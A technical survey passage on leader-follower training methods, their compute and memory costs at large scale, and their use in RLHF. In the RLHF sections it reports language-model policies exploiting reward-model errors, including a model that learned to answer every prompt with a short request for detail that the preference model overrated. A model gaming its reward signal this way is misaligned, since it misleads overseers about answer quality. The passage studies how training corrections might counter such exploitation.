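A leader with a good model of the follower's response could differentiate through the model instead of retraining the follower for each trial. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) trains such a model, called the detective. It is a policy that takes the leader's policy as input and learns to maximize its own return against many different leaders. These are copies of the leader from earlier in its training, with small random changes to their weights.

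At each point in the game, the detective estimates the return from each of its actions without reading the leader's weights. It simulates a few moves against the leader, with random play after the first action. These estimates depend on the leader's behavior, so they can be differentiated with respect to the leader's parameters. The leader's policy gradient then includes an additional term, the leader's return multiplied by the derivative of the detective's log-probabilities with respect to the leader's parameters. This serves as the response term, and computing it requires no Hessian of the follower's objective.

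The main test was the Coin Game. Two players collect coins on a 3 × 3 grid for 50 steps, and taking the other player's coins harms that player. Aghajohari and colleagues compared their agents with POLA's. They approximated a best response with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of the game before each move.

| Opponent | Best Response Shaping agent | POLA agent |
|---|---|---|
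| Tree search | Both sides cooperate fully | Tree search gains by defecting |
| Always defects | −0.11 | −0.03 |
| A copy of itself | 0.33 | 0.23 |

The figures are the agent's average returns. Two players that always cooperate get 0.34 each, and a player that always cooperates against a defector gets −0.31. POLA retaliated more strongly against constant defection, but it predicts only a few steps of its opponent's learning, and an opponent with a stronger reply could exploit it.

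Some of the cooperation comes from self-play, in which the agents also trained against copies of themselves. In a symmetric game, this amounts to sharing rewards. Without self-play, the agents learned to exploit opponents that reply rationally and did not cooperate with their own copies. Best Response Shaping without self-play therefore better shows the effect of the learned response alone, which is to find a leader that does well for itself against a rational follower, as a Stackelberg leader should.

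The detective's accuracy depends on the leaders it was trained against. In the Coin Game, training it without the stored leaders and random changes gave similar but more variable results. Aghajohari and colleagues warn that their method may not supply a wide enough variety of leaders in more complex settings. Inaccurate predictions are a greater risk here than for an ordinary prediction model because the leader's updates push it towards policies where the detective predicts a favourable reply, including policies where that prediction is wrong. Continued training corrects such errors only if the detective adapts to the new leader before the leader's policy changes again.

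## What the leader's gradient costs as the follower grows

Most players in the reinforcement-learning experiments were small networks, but a prover can have 7 billion parameters. The Hessian of such a follower has a row and a column for every parameter, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill almost 200 million terabytes, the combined memory of about 2.5 billion 80-gigabyte GPUs. The work of inverting the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters, as *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) notes, so a chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 11 million years. Even an image classifier with 665,000 parameters, about the size of the discriminator in Wang and colleagues' MNIST run, has a Hessian of 1.8 terabytes.

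### Multiplying by the Hessian without writing it out

The response term is −CᵀH⁻¹b, where b = ∂L₁/∂φ is the gradient of the leader's loss with respect to the follower's parameters. Solving Hq = b first gives a vector q with one entry per follower parameter, and the response term is then −Cᵀq. Computing H⁻¹C first would give a matrix with one column per leader parameter. If the leader has a million parameters and the follower 7 billion, q has 7 billion entries and the matrix has 7 × 10¹⁵.

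Solving for q requires only products of H with vectors. Let g be the follower's gradient and v any fixed vector. The dot product g·v is a single number, and its gradient in the follower's parameters is Hv. For example, if the follower's loss is φ₁²φ₂, g is (2φ₁φ₂, φ₁²). With v = (1, 0), the dot product is 2φ₁φ₂ and its gradient is (2φ₂, 2φ₁), which is the first column of H, obtained without computing the second.

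Zucchet and Sacramento point out that a Hessian-vector product has the same complexity as a gradient, however many parameters there are. The counts in this section treat the two as equal, although a product takes somewhat longer in practice.

### The Neumann series and conjugate gradients

The simplest way to solve Hq = b is to start from q = 0 and repeat

q ← q − α(Hq − b)

with a small step size α. Each repetition adds a term to the Neumann series for H⁻¹, which is the series that truncated unrolling computes when the follower has converged. Unrolling stores the follower's weights at every step, but a converged follower's weights are the same at each one, so the Neumann iteration needs only a single copy.

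The conjugate gradient method uses the same products but chooses each direction and step length from the errors so far. Suppose the follower's curvatures range from 0.01 to 1. With α = 1, the Neumann iteration removes 1% of the error in the flattest direction at each step, so a hundredfold reduction takes 459 products. With error weighted by curvature for both methods, the standard bound for conjugate gradients guarantees the same reduction in 27 products. If the flattest curvature is 0.0001, the counts rise to about 46,000 for the Neumann iteration and 265 for conjugate gradients.

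A larger follower makes each product slower, but it needs more iterations only if its curvatures are more spread out. Stopping early is risky in either case. With curvatures from 0.01 to 1, the bound guarantees only a 27% reduction in the error after five iterations, the number used in Fiez and colleagues' largest run.

Both methods can diverge if H has negative eigenvalues, and Zucchet and Sacramento report that conjugate gradients are much less stable than the other method in practice. Damping fixes this but shrinks the response in flat directions. Zucchet and Sacramento also warn that Hessian-vector products can be hard to implement on large distributed systems, which a 7-billion-parameter follower is likely to need.

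### What unrolling has to store

To differentiate backwards through K training steps, the software needs the follower's state at each step. That state includes the weights, the optimiser's running averages (two per weight for Adam) and the activations, which are the intermediate outputs of every layer. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) observe in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* that a single step of a real-world model typically already fills the accelerator's memory.

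*A Survey on Memory-Efficient Transformer-Based Model Training in AI for Science* (2025) describes gradient checkpointing as trading computation for memory. The method discards some activations and recomputes them during the backward pass. In an unrolled calculation, the software saves the weights and optimiser averages at the start of each of the K steps, then recomputes activations one step at a time during the backward pass. For a 7-billion-parameter follower at four bytes per number, each saved copy takes 84 GB, so ten steps take 840 GB.

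*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that saves still fewer copies. It splits a run of T steps into k segments and saves only the start of each. When the backward pass reaches a segment, REPLAY reruns it, splitting it again in the same way. It stores on the order of k log_k T copies and runs the training 1 + log_k T times. For a thousand steps and k = 10, that is four runs and about 30 copies, which take up 2.5 TB for the 7-billion-parameter follower instead of 84 TB. The reruns must reproduce the original exactly, so the order of the data and every random choice have to stay fixed.

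Kemaev and colleagues instead reduce the memory for activations. Standard software differentiates the follower's backward pass with another backward pass, which must store what the inner one computed. Because the Hessian is symmetric, forward-mode differentiation of the inner backward pass gives the same Hessian-vector product and stores far less. With checkpointing inside the network too, the memory for activations no longer grows with the number of layers.

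Tests of the memory saving used transformer language models on Nvidia H100 GPUs and Google's TPUs. For followers of 57 to 306 million parameters and two to eight unrolled steps, the reordering cut activation memory by about 75% in 80% of the configurations, and the median run was 12% faster. For the largest models, with up to 16 billion parameters, the saving reached a factor of 10 on GPUs and 23 to 25 on TPUs. But at one billion parameters or more, the standard version needed more than ten times the available memory, so even a tenfold saving may not make the calculation fit on one GPU. The figures also exclude the K copies of the weights, which the reordering doesn't reduce.

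An exact gradient through training may still be useless. Engstrom and colleagues found that differentiating standard training runs often gave infinite values, because tiny changes to the set-up produced erratic changes in the trained model. To get useful gradients, they had to choose smoother training procedures. For a small image classifier, this meant a wider network, normalisation before the activation functions and smaller final outputs, which slightly reduced accuracy. A leader that unrolls a long stretch of its follower's training would probably have the same problem, and more memory would not solve it.

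### Structured approximations of the Hessian

Most of the work on inverse Hessians for language models concerns influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The estimated change in the model's parameters, per unit of added weight, is −H⁻¹ times the gradient of that example's loss. This is also the derivative of the follower's best response when the leader's parameters are the example weights, so the approximations of H⁻¹ developed for influence functions carry over directly.

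Researchers usually start by replacing H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs with respect to the weights. For a language model, it equals the average outer product of each token's loss gradient with itself, over tokens sampled from the model. It has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

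Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) treats each weight matrix separately. The gradient for one weight is its input multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the output it contributes to. The product of two weights' gradients therefore contains two inputs and two slopes. K-FAC approximates the average of this product by multiplying the average product of the inputs by the average product of the slopes. It then has to store and invert only two small matrices per weight matrix, one for inputs and one for slopes.

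In the language model Mistral-7B, the matrices that widen and narrow the signal in each layer measure 4,096 by 14,336. The exact Hessian of one of them has 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries, but its two K-FAC factors have 222 million between them. The 64 such matrices hold about half of the model's weights, and their factors take 57 GB. K-FAC assumes that the Hessian's eigenvalues are products of the factors' eigenvalues, whereas a refinement called EK-FAC estimates them directly with another pass over the data (*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025). That adds one number per weight, or 15 GB. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* instead keeps only the smaller factor. For Mistral's matrices, that would avoid inverting the larger factor, which takes 43 times as much computation as inverting the smaller one.

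The best test of the accuracy comes from McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. They took Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after it had trained on facts about invented authors, and used K-FAC to compute a single step to remove the facts about some of them. They compared the result with a model that had never trained on those facts. A statistical test on the removed authors found little evidence of a difference between the two models, with p-values of 0.87 when the step removed 5% of the authors and 0.85 when it removed 10%. The strongest competing method had p-values of 0.63 and 0.02.

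The match was much worse on the authors that the model should have kept. The edited model's answers about them overlapped with the correct ones by 0.61 and 0.52, compared with 0.98 for the model trained without the removed facts. McKinney and colleagues also tuned the size of the step. K-FAC predicted part of how a 7-billion-parameter follower would respond to a change in its data, but a leader relying on it would also have expected large side effects that don't occur in real retraining.

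Fitting the factors for all these layers took two 80 GB H100 GPUs. On Phi-1.5, a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters, fitting EK-FAC on one H100 took about as long as retraining the model on the fine-tuning data. McKinney and colleagues found that fitting time grew roughly in proportion to model size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and that K-FAC, or EK-FAC with fewer samples, was faster with little loss of quality. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that EK-FAC on four A100 GPUs needed a lot of up-front computation and heavy disk use, with an overhead that grew with model size. It concludes that the fit is worthwhile only when many influence scores are needed.

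That condition suits influence functions better than leader-follower training. A researcher studying a finished model fits the curvature once and reuses it for thousands of examples. A leader needs only one solution of Hq = b per update, and the follower's curvature changes as the follower trains. The leader could reuse an old fit for many updates, but the error grows as the follower moves. Many researchers also limit the fit to part of the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) fits separate blocks for selected feed-forward layers only, which treats the other weights as fixed.

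### Simpler substitutes

A diagonal approximation keeps one curvature per weight and ignores interactions between weights. Suppose two weights each have curvature 1 and their cross-term is 0.9. If b = (1, −1), the true solution is (10, −10), but the diagonal approximation gives (1, −1). Gao and colleagues found that diagonal approximations and conjugate gradients both performed well on GANs. On a language model, McKinney and colleagues found the diagonal approximation much worse than K-FAC. The diagonal approximation eventually removed the unwanted facts, but did far more damage to the rest of the model's behaviour.

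Replacing H with the identity is simpler still. Zucchet and Sacramento show that this is a single step of the Neumann iteration with α = 1. Only the product Cᵀb is left to compute, and the version by Gauthier and colleagues needs one additional gradient per sampled answer. Apart from a constant factor, this is LOLA's correction, and it has the same weakness in flat directions.

Giving the follower fewer trainable weights changes the problem being solved, not the method of solving it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix and trains the product of two thin matrices added to it. At a width of 128, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 1 million trainable weights instead of 17 million. Engstrom and colleagues used LoRA at this width to train Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, while a leader chose how often each of 270,679 training examples appeared. Compared with training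 on all the data, the selected data raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5% on a general-knowledge benchmark and from 35.2% to 36.7% on a reasoning benchmark. The leader also showed signs of overfitting to its handful of target examples.

Training only the final layer makes an exact calculation possible. A 7-billion-parameter reward model might represent each text as 4,096 numbers and score it with one weight for each. The Hessian of those weights takes 67 MB and inverts in seconds. With the usual preference loss and a weight penalty, the follower's problem is also strongly convex, so its best response is unique and the implicit formula applies. The answer is exact only if developers freeze the other layers in the real training too. If they retrain the whole reward model, the calculation omits the other layers' response and may get the final layer's wrong as well. For example, when two weights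 have almost the same effect, freezing one doubles the calculated response of the other.

### Two followers instead of a Hessian

The penalty methods described earlier need a second copy of the follower, φ_λ, which minimises L₁ + λL₂ while φ* minimises L₂ as usual. The leader's gradient is then

∂L₁/∂θ(θ, φ_λ) + λ [∂L₂/∂θ(θ, φ_λ) − ∂L₂/∂θ(θ, φ*)]

Let the follower's loss be (φ − θ)²/2 and the leader's φ²/2, with θ = 1. The true total gradient is 1. The penalty method gives 0.91 with λ = 10 and 0.99 with λ = 100. But at λ = 100 the two copies of the follower differ by only 0.01, and the formula multiplies that difference by 100, so an error of 0.001 in either copy changes the gradient by 0.1.

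Flat directions in the follower's loss make λ harder to choose. If the loss is a hundred times flatter, at 0.01(φ − θ)²/2, the true gradient is still 1, but λ = 100 gives only 0.5. Niu and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, in which the distance between the two copies is at most a constant divided by the product of λ and the smallest curvature. A follower with nearly flat directions therefore needs a large λ, which requires training the copies precisely.

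Zucchet and Sacramento derive the same estimator, with β = 1/λ, from research on energy-based neural networks, where it is called equilibrium propagation. They show that with the best choice of β, the bound on the gradient's error grows with the square root of the errors in the two copies, whereas for implicit differentiation it grows in proportion to them. If the copies are accurate to 0.0001, the penalty method's bound is on the order of 0.01. The penalty method's advantage is that it uses only ordinary gradients, which existing training systems for large models already handle.

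### The same rules at two sizes

The table compares the extra work per leader update for the 665,000-parameter classifier and a 7-billion-parameter follower. The figures are based on four bytes per number and the Adam optimiser, and they exclude the original model and the activations.

| Method | Extra gradients | Memory, 665,000 parameters | Memory, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hessian | one per parameter | 1.8 TB | 196 million TB |
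| Conjugate gradients, 10 iterations | 11 | 11 MB | 112 GB |
| Neumann series, 10 iterations | 11 | 8 MB | 84 GB |
| Unrolling, 10 checkpointed steps | 20 | 80 MB | 840 GB |
| K-FAC | 1, after a pass over the fitting data | 7 MB | 57 GB for half the weights |
| Identity in place of H | 1 | 3 MB | 28 GB |
| Final layer only, exact Hessian | 1, after a pass over the fitting data | 1 MB | 67 MB |
| Penalty method, 10 steps for the second copy | 11 | 8 MB | 84 GB |

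Unless the full Hessian is computed, the number of extra gradients is the same at both sizes. A developer with enough computing power to train a 7-billion-parameter follower can therefore include some kind of response term, at perhaps ten to twenty times the computation of a plain leader update. Accuracy is the harder problem, because ten iterations may recover little of the response in flat directions.

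### Fresh text for every follower step

A follower trained by reinforcement learning also has to generate new data for every step. The gradient calculation can process a 500-token answer all at once, but generating that answer takes 500 passes in sequence.

Suppose each prover step uses 64 problems with four answers each, and each answer has 500 tokens, for a total of 128,000 tokens. Unrolling ten steps for one verifier update then takes 1.28 million tokens, written by simulated provers that the developer later discards. Hardware that generates 5,000 tokens a second needs a little over four minutes for this. Over 1,000 verifier updates, unrolling adds 71 hours to the 7 hours of generation needed for one real prover step per update. Checkpointing adds no generation time if the developer saves the text, which takes up only about 5 MB per verifier update.

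Implicit differentiation can use one batch of text for every Hessian-vector product, because the prover stays fixed while the solver runs, but the batch has to be large. In the earlier example with 100-token answers, estimating one second derivative to the chosen accuracy took 124,000 answers. At 5,000 tokens a second, generating them would take 41 minutes per leader update. A penalty method needs text from two provers.

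The KL penalty also helps here. Apart from the factor β, the simpler Hessian that a penalised prover has at its best response is the matrix that K-FAC approximates, so a developer could fit the approximation to the prover's own answers without using their rewards. The covariance formula for a penalised follower takes even less computation. Its response term is the gradient of the average of (ℓ − ℓ̄)r_θ/β over the sampled answers, where ℓ is the leader's loss on an answer, held fixed, and ℓ̄ is its average. Computing this gradient takes one additional backward pass through the verifier and none through the prover, so the work doesn't grow with the prover's size. But the prover must first train close to its best response, which may take thousands of steps, each on newly sampled text.

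When the follower is a reward model, it requires little extra sampling because it trains on text the leader has already written. In Gauthier and colleagues' language-model experiment, the leader wrote eight candidate answers at each of 500 steps, or 4,000 in all, the same number as the baseline without a response term.

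## Language models: a policy that anticipates its reward model's retraining

In the simplest form of RLHF, developers collect human judgements once, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model (the policy) to score highly under that fixed reward model. Any reward model makes mistakes, and training optimises only the score, so the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model overrates. Many developers therefore use iterative RLHF, repeatedly refitting the reward model as the policy changes.

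Refitting alone may not fix the problem. Suppose the policy controls one number, x, how confident its answers sound. People rate the answers 2x − x², which is highest at x = 1, and the reward model scores them wx, where w is its only weight. Each refit on the policy's current answers sets w = 2 − x, so that the score matches people's rating at x. The policy's objective also subtracts a small penalty, 0.05x², for moving away from its starting point at x = 0. Its partial gradient is w − 0.1x, so x keeps rising until it reaches 1.82, where people's rating has fallen to 0.33. Each refit makes the reward model accurate for the policy's current answers, but not for how the rating would change if x changed.

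### Who leads

The policy can be the leader and the reward model the follower. In the example, the leading policy's objective accounts for w becoming 2 − x, so the policy maximises 2x − x² − 0.05x². It settles at x = 0.95, where the rating is almost 1. Makar-Limanov and colleagues chose this order in STA-RLHF (2024). The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes their method as nested optimisation and says that another method, SPAC, keeps this order but replaces the multi-stage updates with a single-timescale procedure. According to Gauthier and colleagues, STA-RLHF relies on heuristic nested gradients, without an analysis of what the response term rewards.

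*PARL* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) reverses the order, making the reward model the leader and the policy the follower, and computes the response term by implicit differentiation. That term contains the Hessian of the policy's reinforcement-learning objective. This Hessian is hard to estimate from samples, but the covariance formula avoids it when the policy stays close to its best response.

Developers refit the reward model after the policy has written its answers, which is a reason to make the policy the leader. But they also want a reward model that still works once a policy has trained against it, and that favors making the reward model the leader. A leading reward model needs an objective that measures how good the resulting policy is, as well as its own accuracy. If the reward model in the example leads and is trained only for accuracy, it can choose w = 0.18. The policy then moves to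 x = 1.82, the predictions are exactly right, and the result is the same as in the ordinary loop.

SAIL, which Ding and colleagues published in 2024, removes the inner problem. A policy with a KL penalty of weight β has a Boltzmann best response, so its probabilities reveal the reward it was optimising, up to a constant:

r(a) = β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + constant

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer *a* to answer *a′* is σ(r(a) − r(a′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The constant cancels in the difference, so developers can write the reward model's loss in terms of the policy alone. For example, suppose β = 0.5 and the ratio of one answer's probability to another's is 2.7 times as high under the policy as under the reference model. This implies a reward gap of 0.5 and a 62% chance that people prefer the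 first answer. The substitution is exact only for a policy that can represent the Boltzmann solution.

### The response term as an extra reward

Gauthier and colleagues keep the policy as leader and rewrite its response term, the parameter-steering term, as a reward for each answer. The policy affects the reward model's loss only through the answers it writes. Let ℓ(a) be the reward model's loss on answer *a*, and let s(a) be the gradient of log π_θ(a) in the policy's parameters θ. The cross-derivative is then C = E[∇ℓ(a) s(a)ᵀ], and the best response moves at the rate

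dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹C = E[I(a) s(a)ᵀ], with I(a) = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(a)

I(a) is the influence function described earlier, applied to one of the policy's answers. The reward model therefore moves towards what it would learn from the answers the policy is making more likely.

Now let ḡ be the gradient of the reward in the reward model's parameters φ, averaged over the policy's answers. The response term becomes E[(ḡ·I(a)) s(a)], which has the same form as a policy gradient. A policy can therefore follow its total gradient through ordinary reinforcement learning on an effective reward:

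r(a) + ḡ·I(a)

If the reward model fits a rating U(a) by squared error, the added part is

ḡ·I(a) = −(r(a) − U(a)) ḡᵀH⁻¹∇r(a)

When the last factor is positive, answers that the reward model overrates lose reward and answers that it underrates gain it. The size of the adjustment depends on how far fitting the reward model to that answer would shift its scores for the policy's other answers. In the example with one weight, the effective reward has slope 2 − 2x at the policy's current x, which equals the slope of people's rating.

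The agreement in the example comes from a general property of squared-error fitting. If a reward model has an adjustable constant and fits ratings by squared error with no penalty on its weights, then once it has converged, its average score over the policy's answers equals their average rating, however crude the model is. A leading policy therefore maximises the average rating minus its own KL penalty. The ordinary policy gradient lacks this property because it depends on how the score varies between answers, not on the average score.

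By this argument, foresight can't correct for biased ratings, because the policy ends up maximising the ratings the reward model is trained on. If raters systematically prefer confident falsehoods, the effective reward adds a bonus for answers that shift the reward model toward that preference. The identity also fails for pairwise comparisons, since these determine only differences between scores. Gauthier and colleagues derive an effective reward for the Bradley-Terry loss too, with the influence averaged over reference answers, but they don't prove that following it leads to a well-aligned policy.

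### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues call it "alignment collapse" when a policy trained without the response term exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. They prove a version of this for a linear reward model with squared error, where the policy plays an exact best response to the current reward model in every round. Each refit then only rescales the reward model's weights, so the policy stays on the line where it started. Under some conditions on the learning rate and the other constants, the policy moves past the best point on that line and settles beyond it.

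They also simulated the linear case in 50 dimensions, only three of which affected the true rating. The standard policy put more and more into the 47 irrelevant dimensions, and its true rating fell. A policy with an approximate response term ended close to the optimum.

The paper's main simulation replaced the linear reward model with a neural network that had two hidden layers of 32 units. The policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and the true rating was 10 at the best point and fell off around it in a bell curve. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy took 15 gradient steps and the reward model trained on the 50 most recent samples. Under standard training, the policy approached the best point and then drifted away. With the correction, it converged close to the best point, and the result held across five random seeds.

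Widening both hidden layers of the reward model to 256 units largely removed the collapse under standard training. Enlarging the store of recent samples from 1 to 500 didn't reliably prevent it, but keeping every sample since the start of training let the standard policy approach the optimum. The one-weight example helps explain both results. A reward model with both x and x² terms, trained on answers from a range of x, would fit 2x − x² exactly, and the ordinary policy gradient would then be correct without a response term.

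So the claim that dropping the response term causes collapse holds when the reward model is too simple to represent people's ratings or has forgotten its earlier data. Keeping old data is simple, and Kirchner and colleagues already do it by training each new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers.

### From the inverse Hessian to two checkpoints

The exact effective reward needs H⁻¹, which is impractical for a large reward model, and the ratings U(a), which are unavailable for new answers. Gauthier and colleagues simplify it in four steps and call the resulting method foresighted policy optimisation (FPO):

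1. Replace H with the identity matrix.
2. Replace the average gradient ḡ with the gradient ∇r(a) for the answer itself, so the correction measures only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score.
3. Use the reward model's current parameters instead of its best response.
4. Estimate the reward model's error from how its score for the answer changed in its latest update.

The first three steps give the "relaxed" correction, −(r(a) − U(a)) |∇r(a)|², multiplied by an adjustable weight γ. This correction needs a rating for each new answer, so it works only with an oracle, a stand-in for human judgement that developers can query at any time. It is proportional to TracIn, an existing estimate of how one gradient step on a training example changes a model's output.

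In the one-weight example, replacing H with the identity makes the outcome depend on γ. The policy settles at x = 0.98 with a rating of about 1.00 if γ = 1, at x = 1.51 with a rating of about 0.74 if γ = 0.1, and at x = 0.52 with a rating of about 0.77 if γ = 10. Here γ takes the place of the inverse curvature, and a single number can do so only if the reward model's loss curves about equally in all directions.

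Gauthier and colleagues tested the first simplification in the ten-dimensional simulation by computing the Hessian every 50 rounds. The policy updates with and without the inverse Hessian pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. But the Hessian had a negative eigenvalue at all 81 checkpoints, as low as −10.2, so the reward model was never at a strict minimum of its loss, and the formula with H⁻¹ wasn't a reliable way to predict the reward model's response. A better test would have retrained the reward model after a small change to the policy and compared the result with both formulas' predictions.

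The last step removes the need for the oracle. A gradient step on the reward model using an answer a changes that answer's score by about −η(r(a) − U(a)) |∇r(a)|², where η is the learning rate. This change is η times the relaxed correction, so the "lookahead" version uses r_t(a) − r_{t−1}(a), the difference between the scores that two successive versions of the reward model give to the same answer. The policy's new answer was not in the data for that update, so the difference approximates the correction less closely than the derivation suggests.

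A policy trained this way optimises r_t(a) + γ(r_t(a) − r_{t−1}(a)), which is the reward model's score extrapolated γ updates into the future. The rule accounts for the reward model's current trend but not for how the policy's own choice would change that trend. Once the reward model stops changing, the correction is zero for every answer, so this oracle-free version can change the path of training and the time spent in bad regions but can't move a resting point. In the one-weight example, x = 1.82 remains a stable resting point however large γ is, whereas the relaxed correction pushes the policy away from it.

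For pairwise comparisons, the reward model's error is its predicted probability that people prefer *a* to *a′*, minus the true probability. The lookahead version estimates this error from the latest change in the margin r(a) − r(a′), divided by the squared norm of the margin's gradient.

### The experiment with Llama

Gauthier and colleagues then tested both corrections on a language model. They trained the policy, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (about a billion parameters), through low-rank adapters. The reward model was DeBERTa-v3-base, a smaller text model already trained to score answers, and they froze every layer except the last, which produces the score. A frozen copy of the policy's starting model supplied the preferences in place of people.

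Each of the 500 rounds used one prompt. The policy generated eight answers of up to 32 tokens, and the algorithm picked the one with the highest score, with or without the response term added as a bonus. One update raised the probability of the chosen answer, and another trained the reward model on the oracle's comparison between that answer and a reference answer. This selection replaces the policy gradient, so the response term is used only to rank the answers.

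Afterwards, the trained policies answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods from models. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers without information about which policy had written each one.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction (with oracle) against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
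| Lookahead correction (no oracle) against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The oracle-free result has a p-value of 0.029 on a one-sided test, or about 0.057 on a two-sided test. If each tie counts as half a win, the win share falls to 52.5%. Training used a single random seed, so the p-value reflects variation between questions and not between training runs, and a second run could well reverse the gap of 41 answers. On the 59 questions classed as adversarial, there were 21 wins, 17 losses and 21 ties. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were close to 49% for all three policies.

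The oracle-aware result is much larger than chance would explain, but its cause is less clear. The oracle rated an answer by how probable its tokens were under the policy's starting model, so the relaxed correction favoured answers typical of that model. This could help by limiting how far the policy drifted during training, without any anticipation. A comparison with the untrained starting model, or with a policy that picked answers by the oracle's rating alone, would have separated the two explanations, but the published comparisons include neither.

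The judge's instructions to penalize confident false statements may also have contributed, since the relaxed policy declined to answer in several of the published examples. When asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, it said it could not provide the information, while the standard policy said about 2%.

The lookahead estimate had the same sign as the reward model's true error for 93% of the 3,649 candidate answers, and it changed which answer the algorithm selected in 224 of the 500 rounds. If the reward model's internal representations of two answers have the same length, the formula gives half the latest change in the margin, so a weight of γ = 350 extrapolates 175 updates ahead. The reward model made only 125 updates in the run, because it accumulated gradients over four rounds before each one. At this weight, the correction is better understood as a strong push in the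 direction of the reward model's latest update than as a forecast.

The follower in this experiment was one layer with fewer than a thousand weights. Its exact Hessian would take up only a few megabytes, so the experiment could have included a comparison with the exact inverse to measure how much accuracy the simplifications lose. The language-model experiment took about ten hours in all and ran on a laptop with a 6 GB graphics card, except for the judging, which ran on a remote service. The result is modest evidence that a correction of this kind is easy to add to a training pipeline, but almost no evidence about a reward model whose many layers all retrain, where the approximations would matter most. A reward model with a single trainable layer is also weak, and collapse was most likely in the simulations when the reward model was weak.

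### When both players are language models

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) trains a policy against another policy. The leader writes an answer to a prompt. The follower receives the prompt, that answer and an instruction to improve it, then writes its own answer. A fixed preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other, and each player trains to have its answer preferred, subject to a KL penalty.

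Their motivation is that group preferences can form cycles, which a single reward score can't represent. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. If the leader writes A, the follower replies with C and the leader wins 40% of the time. Writing B would win 35% of the time and writing C 25%, so the leader always writes A. If both players chose at once, each would write A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and each would win half the time.

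The leader does worse than in the simultaneous game because the follower sees the actual answer. In a standard Stackelberg game the follower sees only the leader's strategy, so a leader that randomised could still win half the time. Seeing the answer also removes the response term. The follower's best reply to an answer doesn't depend on how often the leader writes it, so changing the leader's probabilities doesn't change the follower's best policy. The leader's reward for each answer is still how well it does against the follower's reply. An ordinary policy gradient on that reward is the leader's total gradient, provided the follower has reached its best response.

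For that reason, StackelbergGDA uses no second derivatives and simply trains the follower with a higher learning rate than the leader. The version for language models doesn't use separate learning rates. One model plays both roles under different prompts, and the follower's part of the loss is weighted κ times as heavily as the leader's. Sharing weights saves memory, but each update for the leader also changes the follower directly, which the theory doesn't cover.

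With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best setting was κ = 5. A preference model trained on human ratings scored the leader's answers above the starting model's 73% of the time, and the follower's 80% of the time. Against a model trained with a method that seeks the Nash equilibrium, the leader won 50% of comparisons and the follower won 59%. Training to refine answers clearly mattered, since the follower improved on its leader's answers about 60% of the time, while the Nash-trained model, given the same instruction to improve its own answers, did so 49% of the time.

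These comparisons give the follower a second attempt at each question, so they are better evidence for teaching a model to revise than for any particular order of updates. The evidence on the order comes from varying κ. At half a billion parameters, increasing κ from 1 to 5 raised the follower's win rate over the starting model from 78% to 81% and lowered the leader's from 76% to 72%, and κ = 10 was worse for both players than κ = 5. At 1.5 billion parameters, both players had their highest win rate, 85%, at κ = 1, but the model had learned to answer every prompt with a short request for more detail, which the preference model overrated. If the leader's main problem were an out-of-date opponent, a faster follower should have improved the leader in the smaller model, but it did not.

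Pásztor and colleagues also trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which took about 1,300 GPU-hours. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges answers to general prompts, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 9% to 35% for the leader and 45% for the follower. On IFEval, which checks whether a model followed explicit instructions, accuracy rose from 67% to 72% for the leader but fell to 62% for the follower. Pásztor and colleagues estimate that each training step takes about as much computation as in standard online methods, because it needs only two sampled answers per prompt. This is by far the largest leader-follower experiment in this group, largely because the method has no response term to compute.

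### Searching for a preference model's errors

The same structure can also test the evaluator. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained an ensemble of five preference models on separate data and froze them. They then trained two language models of 1.5 billion parameters against the ensemble. The leader writes an answer that should leave little room for disagreement. The follower reads it and writes an alternative on which the five models disagree as much as possible. Comparisons that split the ensemble are candidates for human labelling, since the preference models are more likely to be wrong about them. On held-out data, the ensemble contradicted a stronger model, used as the oracle, on 24% of all comparisons and on 41% of the tenth that split the ensemble most.

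Uncertainty, meaning how close the ensemble's average prediction is to 50%, predicted error on the fixed data better than disagreement between the models did. The error rate was 47.5% in the most uncertain tenth. But a follower rewarded for uncertainty could get the maximum reward by copying the leader's answer, because every preference model gives two identical answers exactly 50%. A follower rewarded for disagreement would get no reward for copying, because the models' predictions would all be the same.

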